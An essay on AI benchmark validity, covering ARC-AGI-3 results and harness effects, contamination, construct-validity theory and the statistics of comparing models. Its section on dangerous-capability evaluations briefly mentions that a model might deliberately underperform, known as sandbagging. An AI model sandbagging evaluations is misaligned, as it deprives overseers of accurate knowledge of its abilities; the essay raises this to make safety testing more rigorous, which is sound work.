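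By this standard, the design of an ordinary benchmark almost guarantees that it fails measurement invariance, because it records skill but not the prior knowledge and experience used to acquire it. Chollet tried to fix this with puzzles that need only basic ideas, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry, so that people and machines would start with similar prior knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on his tests could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by cost.

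*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical problem that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. If so, a developer could also produce that aptitude by training a model on many such puzzles.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

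Scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, rose from zero with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent at the end of 2024, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Some of the gain may therefore have come from practice with the format, which GPT-3 did not have.

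ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles. The best competition score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 contest, concluded that the leading models reasoned well only where their knowledge was broad enough, and warned of new forms of contamination.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so it measures how much experience of the game a player needs. About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level.

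When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, according to R&D World. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

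High scores on earlier versions of ARC-AGI did not guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4 and 2.6 percent. If the two versions measure the same ability, a gap of about 2 points on ARC-AGI-2 should not become about 70 points on ARC-AGI-3 unless ARC-AGI-3 is far better at separating models of that level. Training and test conditions may also have differed.

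### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Astra's 99.9 percent depends on its harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both:

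| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In this table, the choice of effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter.

OpenAI presents the result as the benchmark's ceiling and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who says Astra has effectively reached human parity. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness was unsuitable for its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Without them, the model had to work out the game from scratch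 at every move. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on those games.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite conclusion. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol. The Next Web adds that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2 percent without it.

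ARC Prize takes a position between these two. It calls Astra a step change in capability and meaningful progress towards generalization, but is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Astra still had to discover the rules of each game, so crediting the result to the harness alone is misleading. But the standard harness is not neutral either. Even when every model uses the same interface, their scores can mean different things, because an interface that discards private reasoning does more harm to the score of a model that relies on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 percent to 70.3 percent with the standard harness. On ARC Prize's results page, where Astra's score comes from the adapter, Astra leads by 100 percent to 97.7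 percent. Someone choosing a model for a product that preserves its reasoning should give more weight to the second comparison.

By Chollet's definition, neither score settles how intelligent Astra is, because counting actions measures a model's experience within a game but not its experience from training. In February Chollet predicted that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark directly. OpenAI says that its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but we still don't know how much Astra had practised on similar games. Its results are strong evidence of efficient learning if it had little such practice, but if it had a great deal, some of its skill came from that practice.

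Other entries show how much of a score can come from preparation and design. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran without internet access and scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and records the confirmed rules in files. Frieder credits the score to the combination of many such design choices. On ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent. Beam 1.0, a far broader model from the company Reflection, scored 23.5 percent in ARC Prize's tests. The two may have been tested on different puzzles, but hardly anyone would conclude that the tiny model is more capable in general.

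Developers can also raise a score by repeating a test and keeping the best result. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and between setups. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points above the average by chance alone. An index that keeps each model's highest result, as the ECI does, will therefore favour models with more published runs.

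### Why a ranking can survive contamination

Rankings can be stable despite these failures. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, and the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998). But the estimated annual fall in price moved from 52 percent to either 21 or 70 percent, depending on the direction of the shift.

Both results can be true if contamination grows steadily over time. Suppose five models, released a year apart, have true capabilities of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and contamination adds 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. Their order is unchanged, but measured progress is 12 points a year instead of 10.

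A correlation of 0.998 can also hide changes among the best models. For *n* models, if *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In a list of 100 models, reversing the order of the top ten still leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.998 with the original ranking. Zhu's result is therefore good evidence that contamination does not explain why strong models rank above weak ones, but much weaker evidence about which of two leading models is better. The check also removes only detected contamination, and training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks may affect the benchmarks that remain.

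### People and models on one scale

Human test norms rely on abilities that usually go together in people. An employer can assume that an applicant who has passed a hard mathematics exam can compare two decimals. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI systems have solved research-level problems and still claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A model that matches a lawyer's exam score may therefore lack skills that the exam does not test because nearly every lawyer has them.

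The same problem appeared in 2026, when researchers added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to a rebuilt version of the ECI. Most people solve nearly all abstract puzzles but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The ECI's formula gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark, so no pair of capability values can fit both results. To produce the one-number version, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

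They then gave each person or model four abilities instead of one. With *g* as the score from guessing and *s* as the S-shaped curve used in the ECI, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) · s(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here each θ is an ability, each *a* is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. Using several abilities allows a person to be ahead on puzzles and behind on science. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the version with a single ability.

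The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. By late August 2026, models were better than every group of people at science and about as good as skilled generalists at agentic work. In fluid intelligence, they were probably better than the average person but worse than experts.

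The science result is an example of a score that means different things for people and models. On a multiple-choice chemistry test, experts in the field scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. The test rewards knowledge of every branch of chemistry, while a working chemist knows a few branches deeply and can run experiments in them. The researchers therefore saw the models' lead as a sign of broad recall more than of skill at doing science.

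Where people fall on the other scales is less certain. Only 6 percent of the possible scores existed, and the calculation reached a stable answer only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that newer models in a family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. People appear to be ahead on the older question-answering tests, but since mid-2024 nobody had given a leading model the tests that define this ability.

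## When a benchmark result supports a broader claim

Measurement invariance is one of several conditions that a score must meet to be read as a measure of general capability. Together these conditions make up construct validity, but psychologists disagree about what construct validity requires. Some require a pattern of relations with other measures, some require a defence of each step in the argument from the score to its use, and some require that the attribute exists and causes the scores.

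### Relations with other measures

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with attributes, such as anxiety, that no single outcome defines. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that researchers give such an attribute its meaning by stating how it relates to other attributes and to things people can observe. Together, these statements form what they called a nomological network. A test gains support as a measure of the attribute when its scores behave as the network predicts.

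In their example, scores on an invented test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, if the test measured anxiety rather than ambition.

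Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, instead of calling it valid or invalid. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16 percent of the test's variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a practical task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36 percent of its variance (0.60 squared) is relevant. The true share probably lies between 36 and 84 percent, and more studies could narrow the range.

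Under this approach, anyone building a capability index must say in advance which outside results should rise with the index and which should not.

### A defence of each step from score to use

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who both worked in educational testing, treated validity as a property of score interpretations. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity covers both what a score means and the social consequences of using it. Kane (1990) wrote in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the evidence required depends on the details of the interpretation. For example, a teacher needs little evidence to use a spelling test to find out which of twenty words a child can spell, but a school needs much more to use the same test to decide who repeats a year.

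*The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies this approach to machine learning. An evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. One of its cases is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When researchers gathered new photographs using the original method, image classifiers did about 11 to 14 percent worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. It also stayed largely the same on other image collections. ImageNet results therefore support claims about which classifiers are better, but not about how often a classifier will be right on other images.

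In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether using it is justified. Even if a benchmark measured hacking skill accurately, a law that banned every model above a certain score could still be a bad one.

### A cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes mercury expand. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

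To meet this standard, the makers of an index would have to say what general capability consists of inside a model and show that changing it changes the scores. Pretraining loss may be part of that cause, but developers have also raised scores without lowering the loss.

A benchmark can pass a check on correlations but fail this one. Suppose the answers to two science benchmarks leaked into the training data of the same models. Scores on the two would correlate strongly, as a network predicts for two measures of scientific ability, but the leak would have caused part of the correlation.

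### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Under his procedure, an evaluator who wants to measure reasoning first writes down a network of what reasoning includes and how it should relate to other traits, before writing any questions. The network might state that reasoning includes continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, should rise with working memory, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The evaluator then builds a benchmark for each narrow task, combines them into a reasoning score, and checks the predictions across many models.

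Freiesleben objects to the causal account, arguing that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as adding numbers. He also objects to Messick and Kane's approach because it does little to explain what a complex construct is. Kane himself accepted that claims about such constructs usually need a network.

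Defenders of the causal account can reply that correlations are never enough, since Thomson's dice produced the same correlations as a general factor. Freiesleben concedes that a good fit doesn't establish a cause, but argues that a real cause would leave correlations behind, so failing the check counts against a network on either account. If no such causal attribute exists, a strict follower of Borsboom would say that benchmarks measure no capability at all. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because talk of capabilities helps people predict what models will do. The causal account need not assume a single cause. *Deconstructing the construct*, a paper Borsboom co-wrote with Schmittmann, Cramer and others, describes attributes as systems of variables that affect one another, much as in mutualism.

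Followers of Kane can more easily reply that a network can be one part of their argument. Freiesleben himself took this position in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, written with Sebastian Zezulka. A government also can't learn from a network whether a particular use of a score is justified.

Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects validation to be easier with AI, because an evaluator can give one model any number of tests. But his example prediction about emotional intelligence would probably fail among models of different ages, because their scores on nearly everything correlate positively. The data alone would not show whether the benchmark is faulty or a theory of human abilities doesn't fit machines, though Freiesleben would usually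 suspect the benchmark first.

### What benchmark makers report

Most benchmark makers provide much less evidence than any of these accounts requires. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

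About 78 percent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks drew any questions at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3 percent relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. For example, examiners who write a mathematics exam that forbids calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

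The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and misses many benchmarks released by companies. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore approximate, but 16 percent is low enough that modest errors would not change the conclusion that most benchmark makers compared models without reporting the uncertainty.

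### Stating a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, the conference version of *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every reported score already assumes some theory of what capability is. An evaluator who reports an average assumes that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random. For AI models, Jo and Wilson think a more realistic formula for the result on question *i* is

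result_i = θ_i + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + ε_i

Here θ_i is the model's true performance on the question and ε_i is random error. The other terms are shifts due to the question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Unlike random errors, these shifts may not cancel as an evaluator adds questions, for instance when one team writes all the questions in a style that suits some models.

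Jo and Wilson gave seven open models eight language tasks with varied wording, then analysed the same answers under different theories. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. Two theories about the underlying skills disagreed more. In the simpler one, recommending films requires social reasoning, so a model that does badly at this gets a low rating for that skill. The other adds world knowledge as a separate skill and gave much higher ratings for social reasoning, because a lack of knowledge could explain some of the failures.

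One proposal is for evaluators to publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which conditions they varied, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. Developers might answer that they need quick comparisons more than theories, or that predicting real outcomes matters more than interpreting scores. Both replies are reasonable for a company that checks scores against its own results. They are weaker when someone claims that models have become better at reasoning, because that claim is about reasoning, not about what the scores predict.

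### From a one-point lead to general capability

Suppose model A scores 58 on an index and model B scores 57, and someone concludes that A is more generally capable. The conclusion depends on a series of claims, each broader than the one before it:

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence required | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does better on these questions | The scoring is correct and the lead is not luck | Several runs of each model | The lead disappears in repeated runs |
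| A does better on similar questions | The questions represent a larger set, and neither model has seen them | A margin of error for the difference, and new questions | B does as well on new questions |
| A does better on other tasks of the same kinds | The choice of tests and weights does not favour A | Leads on independently built tests and under other reasonable weights | A small change in tests or weights puts B ahead |
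| A does better at real work | Whatever raises the index also improves the work | A trial of both models on the same work | B's work is as good or better |
| A has more general ability | The scores reflect an ability that extends beyond the tested fields, and mean the same for both models | Leads on varied tasks, chosen in advance, that neither developer trained for | B leads in whole fields, or A's lead depends on the test software |

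Even the narrowest claim can fail because of measurement error. If each model's index score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85. Two equally good models would then differ by a point or more about 24 percent of the time. Averaging four runs of each model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.42, and a gap of a point or more would occur about 2 percent of the time.

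Repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions. Suppose the index is the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 questions. Only A is right on 10.5 percent of them, only B is right on 9.5 percent, and the models are both right or both wrong on the rest. A therefore leads by 1 percentage point. The standard error of that difference is √(0.20/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8. The evaluator would need about 7,700 unrelated questions to exclude zero.

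This problem affected the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as school grades for American 15-year-olds. When analysts repeatedly redrew the sample of families used for scoring, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

To extend the claim to other tasks of the same kinds, the evaluator could test both models on ten independently built benchmarks. If the models were equally good, A would lead on at least seven benchmarks 17 percent of the time, but on at least nine only 1 percent of the time. The ImageNet studies give some reason to expect the overall order of models to carry over, but they offer little support for a one-point lead. A should also stay ahead when the index's weights are changed modestly.

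For claims about real work, the size of the lead matters most. Suppose each extra index point is associated with a 0.5 percentage point increase in the share of work that clients accept, and individual models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If A leads B by one index point, its expected advantage is half a percentage point, but the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 percentage points. A would do better than B about 54 percent of the time. With a lead of 20 index points, it would do better about 96 percent of the time.

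Training a model for the index can mean that its score no longer predicts how well it does at work. Cronbach and Meehl, citing the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, say that if coaching raises both test scores and performance at school, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only test scores, the test is a poor one. An evaluator can apply the same standard by checking whether a model that gained on the index also improved at work its developer did not prepare it for. The measure of that work needs checking too, since an expert's rating can be as unreliable as the test.

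A claim of general ability requires evidence from tasks very different from those in the index. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who finds a strong common factor in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and takes it for skill with words. Then a test in which people arrange blocks, following mimed instructions, turns out to depend on the same factor, so the researcher has to reinterpret the factor. A's lead would be much better evidence of general ability if it reappeared in tasks this different from those in the index. The evaluator would also have to run each model under suitable conditions, because the choice of test software can change which model leads.

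Even if A leads on every task, the lead could come from many separate abilities, so anyone who claims that one property of A causes it would also need training experiments.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can do a task if it succeeds under some set of conditions. To show that it cannot, an evaluator would have to try every prompt, tool and amount of effort, which is impossible. One success is therefore strong evidence that the model has the ability, though many failures may be weak evidence that it doesn't.

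A success can mislead if the model memorized the answer, for instance, but an evaluator can investigate a particular success. Failures have more possible causes. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) warn in *ECBD*, a framework for designing benchmarks, that some language models respond poorly to certain prompt formats, so a low score may reflect the format and not the capability. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about students. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score no longer means that the student is poor at mathematics.

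In the Fragile Families Challenge, none of 160 models predicted well how young lives turn out. The best result for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The contest had data on only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each. The result is good evidence about predictions from that data, but it doesn't rule out better predictions from better data. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

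Chance also hides abilities. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a model's best results came from answers it rarely gave, so the tasks were possible for it but it was unlikely to solve them in any one attempt. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below shows how often a model with that success rate would succeed at least once in another 100 attempts.

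| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

These figures apply only to the prompt and tools the evaluator used. A better prompt could raise the success rate above any number in the table.

The difference between what a success shows and what a failure shows matters less for claims about reliability. A company that wants a model to process invoices cares how it usually performs with the company's software, so failures under those conditions count fully against the model. One brilliant answer is also weak evidence that a model is generally capable.

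### Decisions that rely on a model's inability

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. A low score on an ordinary benchmark run is not enough to show this. The evaluators have to give the model conditions at least as favourable as those a determined attacker could arrange, including good prompts, suitable tools, many attempts, and further training if the attacker could provide it. They also have to examine why the model failed, because some problems, such as misunderstanding the format of a command, could be fixed in minutes. The model might also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

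How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm from releasing it if it does, and *B* the benefit lost by holding it back if it does not. Holding it back is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the lost benefit, the developer should hold the model back whenever the probability of harm is above 1 percent. Twenty failures with one prompt could not justify confidence that the probability is below that threshold, although they might be enough for a company to decide not to buy the model.

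A low score on a general index is especially poor evidence of safety, because a model with an average total may be strong in the one skill that makes it dangerous. A regulator can reasonably require more testing when a model's index score is high, but should not skip tests for specific dangers because the score is low. A regulator also should not treat two models as very different when their scores are only a point apart, even if they fall on either side of a fixed limit.

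A model's inability to do a task can also be temporary. Two settings changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer who had relied on the lower score would have underestimated what users could soon get from the same model. Developers can allow for this by setting their limit well below the level of skill that would be dangerous and by repeating the tests when better tools appear. Once a model comes close to the limit, the developer can no longer justify releasing it on the basis of its weakness alone, and needs separate evidence that safeguards such as restricted access would prevent the harm.
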